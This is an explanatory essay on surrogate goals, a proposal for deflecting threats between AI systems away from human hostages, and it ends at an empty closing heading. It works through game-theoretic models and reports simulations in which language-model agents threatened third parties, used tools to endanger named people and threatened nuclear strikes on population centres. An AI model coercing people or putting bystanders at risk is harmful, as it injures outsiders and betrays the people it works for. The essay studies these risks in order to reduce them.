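# Whether surrogate goals shield human bystanders from AI conflict

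## Surrogate goals, threats and bystanders

A surrogate goal is an extra goal given to an AI system so that anyone who threatens the system will target that goal instead of the things that matter. The idea comes from research on conflict between AI systems, where researchers worry that capable systems working for different companies or states will try to extort one another, and that some threats will end in real damage.

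Suppose two such systems both want computing capacity. One of them, the threatener, announces that it will cut the power to a town unless the other, the target AI, hands over part of a data centre. The target AI does not work for the town, but its developers trained it to care about human welfare, so it would make concessions to prevent a blackout. Now suppose the developers also gave it a pointless aversion to the threatener burning its own money. If cutting the power would cost the threatener a million dollars, the target AI is exactly as averse to the threatener burning a million dollars as it is to the blackout. The threatener can then demand the same capacity, threaten to burn the money instead, and expect the same answer. If the target AI refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the threatener loses the money and the town keeps its power.

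The threat against the town is the original threat. The threat to burn money is a surrogate threat, and the money is its stand-in target.

### Why threateners carry out threats

A threatener makes a demand and announces the harm it will do if the target AI refuses. The target then either concedes, giving the threatener what it demanded, or refuses. If the target refuses, the threatener either drops the matter or executes the threat, meaning it does the harm it announced.

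Carrying out a threat is puzzling because the demand has already failed by then. Cutting the power costs a million dollars and does not bring the data centre any closer. Game theorists capture this with subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires every player's plan to make sense at each point the game could reach, including just after a refusal. The Effective Altruism Foundation, a charity, notes in its research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* that, by this standard, rational agents who meet only once would never carry out threats, because the threats would not be credible.

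The same agenda gives reasons to expect that threats will be carried out anyway. An agent that deals with others repeatedly may carry out a threat so that they believe its later ones. Humans also show similar behavior. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. People typically reject unfair splits even though this costs them money, which is much like carrying out a threat. AI systems that learn among other agents, or that have humans in the loop, could end up with similar habits.

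A threatener can make its threat believable by removing its own option to back down, and AI systems may be unusually good at this. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AIs, gives the example of an AI that deploys subagents bound to auditable instructions. But a target AI can commit too. If it has credibly committed to refuse, the threatener does best not to threaten it. If the threatener has credibly committed to carry out its threat, the target does best to concede. Both outcomes are stable. But when the two commit at about the same time, each expecting the other to yield, the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, which both would have preferred to avoid.

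In the Center's illustration, two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, with a delay before either can verify what the other has done. Both may prefer not to promise to withdraw their demands if they discover a clash, because an AI known to back down gives its rivals a reason to make incompatible demands.

The two sides could sometimes settle beforehand, but Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show how a settlement can fail even when both sides can make binding agreements. They use the game of Chicken, in which each player either dares or swerves. In their version, a player who dares while the other swerves gets 5, the one who swerves gets 1, and if both dare, each gets −9. A coin toss between the two one-sided outcomes is worth 3 to each player on average, which looks good compared with −9.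 But if each player expects to dare while the other swerves, each expects 5, and neither will agree to the coin toss. Each also has an incentive to profess that expectation, whether or not it is sincere.

So even very capable bargainers will probably end up executing some threats. Surrogate goals are meant for those cases.

### The platinum sphere

The standard example comes from Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017). Alice wants to make money but cares even more about staying alive, so a second agent, Bob, can threaten to kill her unless she pays. To guard against this, she replaces her original utility function U with U′ = U + V, where V gives great weight to preventing the existence of a platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 cm. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere. If Alice refuses to pay and he makes it, she is still alive and nothing bad has happened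 by her original standards.

Preventing platinum spheres is a practical surrogate goal because spheres of that size rarely turn up, so Alice can go on earning money and staying alive without spending effort on it. Baumann doubts that humans can deliberately change their own goals in this way and thinks advanced AI systems are more realistic users.

The trick does less than it may seem to. Alice may well still pay, because the sphere now really does horrify her and Baumann wants her to respond to threats just as she did before. In the example of the towns, suppose that a threatener makes a hundred threats to cut the power. The target AI concedes to eighty and refuses twenty, and the threatener carries out all twenty. With a surrogate goal that works perfectly, there are still a hundred threats and eighty concessions. The threatener burns money twenty times instead of causing twenty blackouts,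 but the target gives up just as much computing capacity. Baumann acknowledges that surrogate goals don't prevent the loss of resources to extortion or stop a malicious agent from using those resources to grow more powerful.

Surrogate goals deliberately leave threats as profitable as before. A defence that makes threats less profitable, such as publicly refusing to give in, gives threateners a motive to punish whoever adopts it. The punishment would target the agent's original goal, because that is all the agent cares about when it chooses its defence. Baumann does not consider this decisive and would welcome combining surrogate goals with tougher measures. Preventing threats altogether would be better still, but nobody yet knows how to do so reliably.

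More recent work replaces the sphere with burned money. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) describe Bob, whose AI agent makes business decisions for him, and Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertisements. The cost of burning money is clear, so it is easy to match to the cost of the original threat. The paper also reports the first experiments with surrogate goals in language models. Earlier work was conceptual and mathematical.

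### Where the idea came from

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, while working at the Center. Baumann's post of December 2017 was the first published account and coined the term. The Effective Altruism Foundation points to earlier related work by Raub in 1990 on "preference adaptation", in which players of a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma change their own preferences to reach a better result for both.

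The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky independently arrived at a similar idea in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), which discusses outcomes worse than everyone's quick death. He was concerned that an AI containing a full description of human values would also contain a description of their worst violation. An extortionist could exploit that description, or a random error could flip the sign of the AI's goals and cause it to make things as bad as possible. As a patch, he considered adding a term W to the human values V. According to W, the worst possible event is that someone writes a particular meaningless string on a piece of paper. Extortionists would then threaten to write the string, and an AI with flipped goals would fill the universe with paper.

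Yudkowsky did not think the patch would work. The AI would notice that people would write the string only because the AI minds it, so it would leave W out when it designed its successor. Baumann replies that the agent could also care about keeping its new goals, though he concedes in a footnote that it is not clear how to implement this. He adds that the problem seems to vanish for an agent that chooses the best policy in advance and sticks to it, since such an agent can take surrogate threats seriously without rewriting its goals. The difficulty therefore seems real for some designs but not others. It matters to the town because if an AI drops its surrogate goal, the power supply again becomes the best thing to threaten.

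Oesterheld and Conitzer later gave the idea a more general, mathematical form in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022). A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change in how agents bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off, however they would have bargained without it. A well-made surrogate goal is roughly an SPI, since the threatener is still as likely to get a concession and the target AI no longer risks what it originally cared about.

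### Principals and bystanders

"Every one of them" means every player. In the opening example in Oesterheld and Conitzer, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, might go to war over a desert with oil under it. Their SPI has the two countries send leaders without armies and treat a clash of demands between the leaders as seriously as they would have treated the war. The desert is "sparsely populated", but the game assigns payoffs only to the two countries, not to the inhabitants. The inhabitants would presumably be better off without a war, but the definition of an SPI does not guarantee that.

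A conflict between AI systems can affect both principals and bystanders. A principal is a person or group on whose behalf an AI acts. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) uses the word this way for humans who delegate to machines that then interact with one another. A bystander is a human or other sentient being whom the conflict can harm, but who is neither one of the fighting agents nor a principal of one. Animals can be bystanders, and so can AI systems that have experiences and take no part in the conflict.

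Whether someone is a principal or a bystander depends on whom the AI works for. If the target AI ran the town's services on the council's behalf, the townspeople would be its principals. In the example it works for someone else, so they are bystanders. The threatener targets them because the target AI cares what happens to them, which makes them hostages, a specific kind of bystander. A village further down the same power line may also lose power, although neither AI has considered it. The villagers are bystanders but not hostages, and conflicts can affect such people in several other ways.

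The literature on surrogate goals has mostly focused on the agent and its principal, as in the example where Alice's sphere protects Alice. Oesterheld and colleagues define a surrogate goal by its ability to deflect threats from "what the principal cares about", and they require the surrogate to be harmless "to us", meaning the people who deploy the agent. A surrogate could meet that requirement and still hurt somebody else. Yudkowsky's version hardly raises this issue because the AI's goals include human values as a whole, so protecting those goals means protecting people generally. The issue arises when an AI acts for one company or one state.

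Baumann comes closest to discussing the hostage case. He observes that if an AI controls valuable resources and infers its goals from human preferences, a rival might threaten to violate those preferences in the most effective way, such as by killing people. He suggests that surrogate goals might help there. Oesterheld and colleagues also briefly mention outsiders, remarking that an original threat by one player against another may involve a third player, whom a simple surrogate threat would not affect. They raise this as a conceptual problem because it makes it harder to say what behaviour the surrogate goal should produce, but for the third player, being unaffected could be the main benefit.

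If a surrogate goal leads the threatener to threaten to burn money instead of harm hostages, the hostages are safe from the original threat. But adding the goal is not enough to make the threatener switch, and the switch does not protect the villagers down the line if the conflict reaches them some other way. The threatener also still gets whatever the target AI concedes. If that is computing capacity, an agent that was ready to black out a town now has more of it. Protecting outsiders therefore requires a separate account of when a device built to protect one side of a conflict also protects people on neither side.

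## How a conflict between AI systems can harm people outside it

A conflict between AI systems can harm outsiders in four ways, and a surrogate goal bears on each of them differently.

In the blackout, the townspeople are hostages, while the villagers down the line suffer a side effect of the fighting. Farmers would suffer one too if their irrigation failed because one AI had disabled the pumps that cool its rival's machines. Other people are harmed by what the target AI concedes. If the data centre it hands over also ran a hospital's booking system, the patients suffer even though nobody has carried out a threat. Finally, an AI may harm people because it wants them harmed, in which case it might black out the town without demanding anything.

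A surrogate goal only redirects threats, so it directly addresses only hostage-taking. It can also reduce the side effects of fighting, but only when the fighting carries out a threat and something harmless could replace it. It doesn't change concessions, and an AI that wants people to suffer gains nothing from a harmless substitute.

### Hostages

If an AI would give something up to keep people safe, its rivals have a reason to threaten people. Suppose the AI would give up a tenth of its computing capacity to prevent a blackout. Anyone who can credibly threaten a blackout could then extract up to a tenth of that capacity. A rival would gain nothing by making the same threat to an AI that only maximises profit, unless the blackout would also drive away the AI's customers or expose its owner to lawsuits.

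This is why Baumann worries about AIs that infer human preferences. An AI that has learned what humans want has in effect also learned what they most want to avoid, and a threatener will look for the worst violation of those preferences that it can bring about with little effort.

The more widely an AI cares about others, the more of them can be used as hostages against it. An AI loyal to one company mainly exposes that company's people, while one that cares about everyone also exposes people who have never heard of it, as well as animals or digital minds if it cares about them. This is a poor reason to build indifferent AIs, because they would have no reason to spare bystanders when they fight and fewer scruples about taking hostages themselves.

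The likelihood of hostage-taking is still a matter of informal argument. In an online discussion about severe suffering among people alive today, one commenter argued that if at least one AI is aligned with human interests, other AIs may have an incentive to harm living humans to blackmail it. The original poster thought this made sense but replied that it would require several conditions to hold together. Someone would have to solve alignment, a second AI would have to appear before the first took control, and the second AI would have to prefer this kind of blackmail to its other tactics. If the hostages were simulated minds, the blackmailer would also have to convince the target that they could feel anything. Neither side gave a calculation, but the commenter still thought the scenario likely in a world with ten to a hundred AIs.

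The reply is right that these conditions multiply, but the one about solving alignment is stricter than it needs to be. A rival only has to believe that the target AI would concede something to keep people safe, even if the target does not fully share human values. An ordinary commercial system trained to avoid deaths might qualify. The choice of tactic seems the more serious hurdle. A threatener could also go after the target's hardware or money, and it will choose people only if harming them wins a larger concession for the same resources and risk. Surrogate goals are meant to change that comparison by giving the threatener something else to threaten that would win an equally large concession.

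The commenter added that AIs would foresee the danger and keep their real preferences secret. Secrecy might discourage some threats, but it might also lead threateners to guess at those preferences and harm people the target AI never cared about.

### Side effects and concessions

Whether a surrogate goal helps bystanders depends on what the fighting is for. Suppose the threatener says it will jam the target AI's satellites unless it gets a data centre. The jamming would also knock out ambulance dispatch for a whole region, which neither AI has considered. If the surrogate goal leads the threatener to burn money instead, the ambulances keep running, and patients benefit even though nobody designed the surrogate goal to protect them.

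Suppose an AI seizes a power station because it needs the electricity. It is not carrying out a threat, and burning money would not give it the power it needs. The same is true of an AI that bombs a rival's factories so that the rival cannot strike back. The attacker benefits directly from the harm it does, so a surrogate cannot replace it.

*The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation in which four language-model agents drew on a shared resource, such as a fishery, for up to 12 rounds, talking to each other before each decision. In some runs, the researchers scripted one agent to misbehave in one of six ways, including taking more than its share, threatening the others and punishing them. When all four agents ran on GPT-4.1-mini and cooperated, the resource lasted all 12 rounds. With one uncooperative agent, it lasted 5.2 rounds on average and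 never the full 12.

The resource collapsed fastest when the agent was greedy or rushed to take its share first. Threats did less damage, and punishment did the least, because the agent punished only when others overused the resource. The simulation included no outsiders, but a coastal town that lived off such a fishery would lose its catch in all of these cases. A surrogate goal might help with the threatening agent, but it would do little about the greedy one, because that agent is after the fish itself.

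If the target AI makes concessions, people who depended on the resources it gives up will bear some of the loss, whether or not it has a surrogate goal.

### Why capable AIs might fight

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) examine whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans across most tasks, would avoid such conflict. They call a conflict costly if there is some other outcome that every agent involved would have preferred, and they ask how rational agents could end up in one. Their answer builds on the political scientist James Fearon's explanations of why rational states go to war.

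One cause of conflict is private information. Country A may not know how willing Country B is to fight, and may attack because it thinks the chance that B will back down is high enough to justify the risk. If both sides could prove how strong and determined they were, they could settle. AIs might do this by letting rivals inspect copies of them, but inspection could also reveal weaknesses they want to hide.

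A surrogate goal matters here if the misjudgement leads to an executed threat. A threatener may overestimate how much the target AI will give up to keep the town's lights on, demand too much, and cut the power when the target refuses. With a working surrogate goal, the threatener burns money instead. If the misjudgement leads straight to an invasion, the surrogate goal has no effect.

Agents may also fight because they cannot commit to peace. If Country A expects Country B to become much stronger soon, A may attack now. Both would prefer a deal in which B promised not to exploit its future strength, but nothing would hold B to that promise. It is hard to see how a surrogate goal could help, since A attacks to weaken B, and B would stay just as strong if A instead created a platinum sphere or burned some of its own money.

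Incompatible commitments, such as two AIs each locking in a demand for 60% of the same resource, are the central case for surrogate goals. Clifton and colleagues point out that transparency and reliable promises cannot fully solve this problem, because agents will sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to. Agents could agree in advance to bargain again if their commitments clash, which might help. But if a threatener still carries out its threat, the only thing left to influence is what it destroys, which a surrogate goal changes.

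Better tools for making commitments might even increase total losses, because agents that can commit more credibly could be emboldened to commit to threats more often. More threats against hostages would then be carried out, so the need for a stand-in would be greater.

AIs may also lack the tools for peace when they first need them. Early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can design transparent successors or inspect a rival's workings. An AI that stopped to build a more transparent successor could fall dangerously behind. In conflicts between very complex civilisations, the facts that determine how willing each side is to fight may be too complicated for anyone to verify.

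### Agents that want the harm

In the cases described so far, fighting leaves everyone involved worse off. That may not be true if an agent has what Clifton and colleagues call conflict-prone preferences. In the extreme case of pure spite, an agent behaves as though its goal were to minimise another agent's utility. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its counterpart indefinitely than accept any settlement other than the one it most prefers.

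Clifton and colleagues think these extremes are unlikely. Milder versions are more plausible and make the other causes of conflict worse. A somewhat spiteful agent counts its rival's losses as partial compensation for its own, so it will accept fewer settlements and start more fights.

Training could produce such preferences by accident. If developers select the agents that do best relative to their opponents, an agent can benefit from lowering its own score when doing so lowers an opponent's score by more. Biologists have proposed similar pressures to explain how spite evolves. An AI could also learn hostility from human data by copying biases that make people more aggressive than they would endorse on reflection.

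A surrogate goal fails against an AI that values the townspeople's suffering for its own sake, because burning money doesn't give that AI what it wants. It may harm them without making a demand, and then it makes no difference how the target AI would have responded to one.

The outcome is less clear if the spite is directed at the target AI. An agent that wants to minimise the target's utility can do so by burning money, if the target truly minds that, so it might direct some of its spite at the stand-in. Yudkowsky's patch relied on this effect to protect humans from an AI with flipped goals. But he made the meaningless string worse than anything else that could happen, whereas the target AI in the town example minds the burned money exactly as much as the blackout, so a spiteful agent able to do both would do both.

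An unforgiving agent might be easier to redirect, since burning money punishes a target that hates it. Whether the agent would settle for that depends on what it counts as punishment. For conflict-prone preferences in general, Clifton and colleagues recommend finding and removing the training environments that reward them, and developing ways to detect and train out conflict-prone behaviour.

### Do today's AI agents threaten people?

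AI agents do coerce each other in simulations, at least when told to. The most direct evidence comes from *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers knew of no earlier study specifically of coercion between AI agents, although others had shown models resorting to blackmail in hypothetical settings.

In the main experiments, one agent asks another to approve something it should reject, such as a report with an undisclosed flaw. The requesting agent has instructions to do whatever it takes and to use coercive threats. It also has ordinary-looking office tools for filing a complaint against the reviewing agent or reporting a named person to an employer or a research consortium. Nobody tells the agent that these tools give it leverage, so it has to discover this by looking up the state of the project, where it may learn, for instance, that a young scientist's tenure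 depends on the report.

Across 10,800 of these conversations, the requesting agent made a threat in 61% and threatened a third party in 40%. The models differed enormously.

| Requesting model | Made any threat | Threatened a third party | Used a tool that put a named person at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 87% | 65% |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 74% | 91% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 98% | 61% | 64% |
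| GPT-5.4 | 71% | 18% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some of the named people work on the requesting agent's own project, so not all of them are strictly bystanders. But the agent uses them much as a threatener uses hostages. In one conversation, Grok 4.20 told the reviewer that it would report the product lead to human resources over any rejection or delay.

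These threats had little effect. When the reviewing agent rejected a request after a threat, it stated in 77% of cases that the threat had no bearing on its assessment. It never gave a threat as its reason for approving a request. Assigning an agent to coerce raised approval rates by only about six percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.6, which made no threats, won approval in 18% of conversations, the same rate as Kimi K2.6. The reviewers may have responded to the arguments that came with the threats. Smith and colleagues also consider whether the arguments let reviewers yield to the threats without appearing to.

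The reviewers behaved roughly like AIs that nobody can coerce by threatening hostages, but the hostages were still not safe. In 65% of the conversations with a threat, the requesting agent also used a tool that put a named person at risk, sometimes to show that its threat was serious. So the argument that an indifferent AI gives its rivals no reason to threaten people holds only if the rivals recognise the indifference and act on it. Here the prompt pushed the requesting agents to coerce regardless. They also had more authority than such agents would usually have, so the experiment shows how models use leverage once they have it but provides little evidence about whether they would seek it.

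In another setting, two assistants negotiated a meeting time, each on behalf of a different person. The coercing assistant got its preferred slot in 53.5% of runs, but 44.7% ended with no meeting, which was worse for both sides. The coercing assistant was instructed not to compromise, so this was a very mild case of one side committing to a demand and the other refusing it. A tight message limit may have inflated the share of failures.

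AI models also make threats without being explicitly told to coerce. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and privately chose an action, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Opponents backed down after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats and demonstrations as well as strikes. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession.

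In one game, Gemini threatened a full nuclear launch against its rival's "population centers" unless the rival stopped all operations. If the rival AI acts for its country's citizens, those citizens are its principals, and the bystanders would be people in neighbouring countries. The threat is still meant to influence an AI leader by putting civilians at risk. GPT-5.2 never threatened civilians in this way, even at its most aggressive.

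GPT-5.2's restraint did not always help. In another game it chose several nuclear strikes, limited to military targets in the disputed territory. The simulation included random accidents that could make an action more extreme than intended, and one of them turned the strikes into a full strategic nuclear war. Payne stresses that the scenarios are artificial and that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. But as the accident illustrates, an AI that tries to spare bystanders in any armed conflict may lack the control to do so.

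## When a threat moves from hostages to the stand-in

A threatener will switch from threatening the town to threatening to burn its own money only if it benefits from switching. Five conditions must hold. The target AI must concede to the surrogate threat as often as to the threat against the town, and carrying out the surrogate threat must cost the threatener slightly less. The threatener must believe both of these things. It must also gain nothing from the blackout itself and be unable to do better by threatening the town and the money together.

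If all five conditions hold, the threatener can get the same concessions with less effort by threatening the target AI's money, and the town keeps its power even when the target AI refuses. Some of these conditions must be met almost exactly.

### A worked example

Take the blackout again, and count the threatener's gains and losses in units of $100,000. The computing capacity it demands is worth 100, and the target AI concedes with probability 0.7. Cutting the power costs 10, the million dollars of the original example. The developers have now made the target AI as averse to the threatener burning $900,000 as it is to the blackout, so the surrogate threat costs 9. The threatener carries out its threat whenever the target refuses, and a blackout does the townspeople harm of 1,000 on a separate scale. The threatener can then expect:

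- from the threat against the town, 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 10 = 67
- from the surrogate threat, 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 9 = 67.3

So it threatens the money. Three in ten threats are still carried out, but the expected harm to the town falls from 0.3 × 1,000 = 300 to 0.

The discount from 10 to 9 matters because, as Oesterheld and colleagues point out, an AI that cares equally about two threats that cost the same to carry out leaves the threatener indifferent between them, and an indifferent threatener might still choose the town. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) builds the discount into a definition. A target's policy is α-concession-equivalent if, for any demand, the target is as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible original threat that would cost the threatener α times as much to carry out. In the example, α is 10/9, or about 1.11. When α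 is just above 1, DiGiovanni drops the α and calls the policy concession-equivalent.

The threatener keeps the small saving, and DiGiovanni acknowledges that it might raise its demands very slightly in response. Otherwise it has no reason to ask for more than before.

### Conceding equally often

Suppose the target AI concedes to surrogate threats with probability 0.69 instead of 0.7. The surrogate threat is then worth about 66.2 to the threatener, who goes back to threatening the town. The break-even probability is just over 0.697, so a target that is even slightly less likely to concede to threats of burning money than to threats of blackouts loses the whole benefit of the surrogate goal.

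The target has a reason to resist a surrogate threat more firmly than the original one, because its principal loses nothing when somebody else burns money. DiGiovanni's definition covers only how an AI responds to threats, so an AI could follow it as a rule without caring whether the money burns. Such an AI would be tempted to break the rule every time it faced a surrogate threat, but an AI with a real surrogate goal would not, because by its own standards burning the money is as bad as the blackout.

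Even then, equal stakes lead to equal behaviour only if players treat two games alike when renaming the actions and rescaling each player's payoffs turns one game into the other. Sauerberg and Oesterheld make this assumption explicitly in their mathematical work on SPIs. In one of their examples, two players of Chicken commit to side payments and substitute outcomes that turn every payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5. If both dare, each now gets −2 instead of −9, but the outcomes keep their order and relative distances. Players who look only at payoffs should therefore dare and swerve exactly as before.

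That assumption is reasonable for agents that choose by comparing payoffs, but less safe for an AI that learned its responses from human text, where blackouts are frightening and burning banknotes is merely odd. Experiments have begun to test how closely language models can meet it.

Developers can also put the threatener at a disadvantage long before anyone makes a threat. If they know that refusals will cost only the threatener's money, they may train an AI that refuses more often. The threatener may foresee this and decline to use the stand-in. DiGiovanni describes two conditions that might reassure it. Under participation independence, an agent bargains as it would have if its counterpart had not taken part in the SPI. Under foreknowledge independence, it bargains as it would have if it had known in advance that the counterpart would not take part.

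DiGiovanni states these conditions for the demands an agent makes, but they also apply to a target's refusals. A target AI might refuse 40% of all threats, whether against the town or the money, because its developers expected threateners to use the stand-in. If they had known that this threatener would ignore it, they would have chosen 30%. The AI treats both threats alike and satisfies participation independence, but it violates foreknowledge independence. If the threatener does ignore the stand-in, the town's expected harm is 400 instead of 300. Whether counterparts would insist on the stricter condition remains an open question, but the town has good reason to want it.

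The order in which the developers make their decisions may help. An AI that adopts the surrogate goal before deciding how tough to be will care about the fire when it decides, whereas someone with no stake in the fire who sets the policy beforehand loses nothing by being tough. DiGiovanni therefore takes seriously the view that surrogate goals work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments.

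### Keeping the surrogate threat slightly cheaper

Baumann calls a surrogate goal threatener-friendly if it makes threats more attractive, threatener-hostile if it makes them less attractive, and threatener-neutral if it does neither. A surrogate goal should ideally be as close to neutral as possible, since a hostile change may provoke punishment and a friendly one encourages extortion. In the example, the discount makes the surrogate goal very slightly friendly, which is a downside of moving the threat.

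It is hard to control how attractive the sphere is as a target. The cost of making a platinum sphere could fall with better mining technology or rise if industry uses up the platinum. It also differs between threateners. Death threats are illegal and threats to make spheres are not, so the sphere could be a much more attractive target than Alice's life, even if Alice cares about both equally.

Baumann proposes tying the stand-in to the original goal, so that whatever makes one easier to threaten does the same for the other. An AI could have a function that picks a suitable surrogate goal for each set of circumstances, instead of a single fixed one. In a simple version, the sum burned would depend on what the threatener would spend or lose on the original threat. But the developers would have to know this, and the expense of getting into a substation is only part of it. The threatener may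 also face lawsuits, retaliation or the loss of its allies, and it probably knows more about these than the developers do.

This private information is a problem, as Baumann explains in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018), because the threatener may know something that makes the town the better choice to threaten, even when everything the target AI knows favors the stand-in. The threatener then keeps threatening the town. The straightforward remedy is a larger discount, but that weakens the target AI's bargaining position.

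*Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this. If the target concedes, it loses R and the threatener gains R. If it refuses, the threatener either does nothing or carries out the threat, in which case the target loses T and the threatener gets a payoff θ that only the threatener knows. Usually θ is negative, but it may be positive if, for example, a reputation for carrying out threats is worth more than what the threatener loses by carrying one out. The threatener carries out the threat only if θ is at least zero, so the target concedes if R < P(θ ≥ 0) × T.

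Now add a fully credible surrogate goal. Executing the original threat gives the threatener θ_O, and executing the surrogate threat gives it θ_S. It uses the stand-in only if θ_S > θ_O. If p is the probability that a threat ends in execution, the target gains on average

p × T × P(θ_S > θ_O).

Against this stands an expected bargaining loss of

β × E[(θ_S − θ_O)⁺] / 2,

where β, between 0 and 1, measures how credible the threat is (Baumann writes it as α), and the plus sign means that the difference counts only when it is positive. The loss comes from the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for how two parties would split what they save by avoiding a clash. If carrying out the threat costs the threatener C, the formula gives it β(T − C)/2. Each unit by which the surrogate threat is cheaper therefore earns the threatener another β/2.

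Baumann illustrates the trade-off with normally distributed payoffs θ_O and θ_S, which both have a standard deviation of 1, with θ_S higher by μ on average. At μ = 0, half of threateners prefer the stand-in, and the target loses about 0.28β in bargaining power. At μ = 2, 92% prefer it and the loss is about 1.03β. At μ = 3, 98% prefer it and the loss is about 1.50β. Without private information, a tiny discount would be enough to make every threatener prefer the stand-in.

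Baumann concludes that for some values of T, p and β, a surrogate goal may not be worth adopting at any discount, though it is plausibly worthwhile when T is large. The model has no outsiders, but in the hostage case T is how much the target's side minds the blackout. The townspeople would like a large discount, since they bear the harm from every threatener that the stand-in fails to attract, but it would reduce the bargaining power of the target's side. If that side minds the blackout less than the townspeople do, it will probably choose a smaller discount than they would want.

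A threatener may also be unsure how well each threat would work. In a companion model, Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, combines everything that makes a goal a good target into a single quantity, its vulnerability. This includes how much the target cares, how much execution costs and how third parties would react. Let X_i be the threatener's estimate for the initial goal, X_s its estimate for the surrogate goal, and U(x) the utility of threatening a goal with vulnerability x. The threatener switches only if

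E[U(X_s)] > E[U(X_i)].

If U is a straight line, the stand-in needs only a slightly higher average vulnerability. A threatener that dislikes risk needs more persuading. One of Baumann's examples uses U(x) = 1 − 1/x, which describes a threatener for whom a nearly invulnerable target would be a disaster and a very vulnerable one only a modest bonus. Both estimates have lognormal distributions, with parameters μ and σ² for the mean and variance of their logarithms. The condition becomes

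μ_s − σ_s²/2 > μ_i − σ_i²/2.

Suppose the threatener knows exactly how vulnerable the town is, so that σ_i is 0, but is unsure about the stand-in. If σ_s is 1, the stand-in has to be about 2.7 times as vulnerable as the town on average before the threatener switches, and if σ_s is 2, about 55 times. Baumann notes that the target can probably influence the average more easily than the threatener's uncertainty, which makes the loss of bargaining power worse.

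Hostages are poorly protected under these assumptions because they are a familiar target. A threatener can roughly predict how an AI that cares about people will respond to a threat to kill some of them, while a newly invented aversion has no track record. A threatener that likes risk could be easier to redirect to the stand-in, since uncertainty about the stand-in would make it more appealing. Baumann doesn't claim to know which kind of threatener is realistic.

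### Whether the threatener believes it

These models leave out the possibility that the surrogate goal is fake. If it is, the target AI will ignore the threat and the threatener will burn its money for nothing. In the worked example, the surrogate threat is worth 67.3q − 9(1 − q), where q is the threatener's confidence that the goal is real. This reaches 67 only if q is at least about 99.6%.

DiGiovanni suggests a larger α to compensate threateners for this risk, but in the example that achieves very little. Even if the surrogate threat cost nothing to carry out, it would be worth 70q, and the threatener would still need to be about 95.7% confident to prefer it. The threatener's main risk is missing out on the concession, and lowering the cost of the fire doesn't reduce that risk. A larger α helps more when execution is expensive. If cutting the power cost 100 instead of 10, the threat against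 the town would be worth only 40, and any threatener more than about 57% confident would prefer a free surrogate threat.

Since the threatener acts on its beliefs, a convincing bluff would protect the town as well as a real surrogate goal, at least for a while. The threatener would burn its money, get nothing and presumably learn from the experience. Baumann is wary of bluffing because a threatener that sees through it will threaten the original goal instead. If the surrogate goal is real but the threatener thinks it is fake, the target still cares about its original goal and responds to threats against it as before. The result is no worse than if the target had never adopted a surrogate goal, and the expected harm to the town stays at 300.

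Proving that a surrogate goal is real is difficult for two reasons. First, once Alice truly dreads platinum spheres, she would rather nobody knew, because the knowledge invites threats. Baumann therefore recommends announcing the change before making it. Second, people mostly infer an agent's goals from what it does. For example, someone who keeps avoiding death evidently wants to live. But an agent ideally spends no effort on its surrogate goal, so observers see no sign of it.

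This problem is especially bad for hostages. An AI that cares about human welfare will show it every day, by warning people of dangers or keeping hospitals supplied, but it may go years without encountering anyone who wants to burn a million dollars. The AI could prove its sincerity by spending resources on preventing such fires, but those resources would be wasted. Baumann also considers a dormant surrogate goal, where the AI cares about spheres only when someone creates them to carry out a threat. This avoids the waste but gives observers even less evidence of the goal. It also requires the AI to distinguish threats from ordinary offers to trade, which is hard.

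AI systems may be better able than humans to prove what their goals are. Their developers could make those goals transparent to everyone, or a threatener could run a faithful simulation of the target to see how it reacts. The developers could also include the surrogate goal from the start, so there would be no change to conceal. DiGiovanni suggests that a surrogate goal might be easier to verify than other kinds of SPI. A counterpart might only need to check that the AI has the goal and fully controls the bargaining, not how it would have behaved without the SPI.

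The threatener must also expect the surrogate goal to last. Yudkowsky feared that an AI might drop it, and Baumann adds that the AI might adopt another surrogate goal to protect the platinum sphere. A chain of stand-ins would not in itself hurt the town, but a threatener that lost track of the current one would threaten the town instead. Yudkowsky sketches a fix in which the stand-in is something that would happen at least once anyway, which gives the AI a reason to keep caring about it. The AI would also give it so little weight that preventing it takes little effort.

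### Conceding less often to hostage takers

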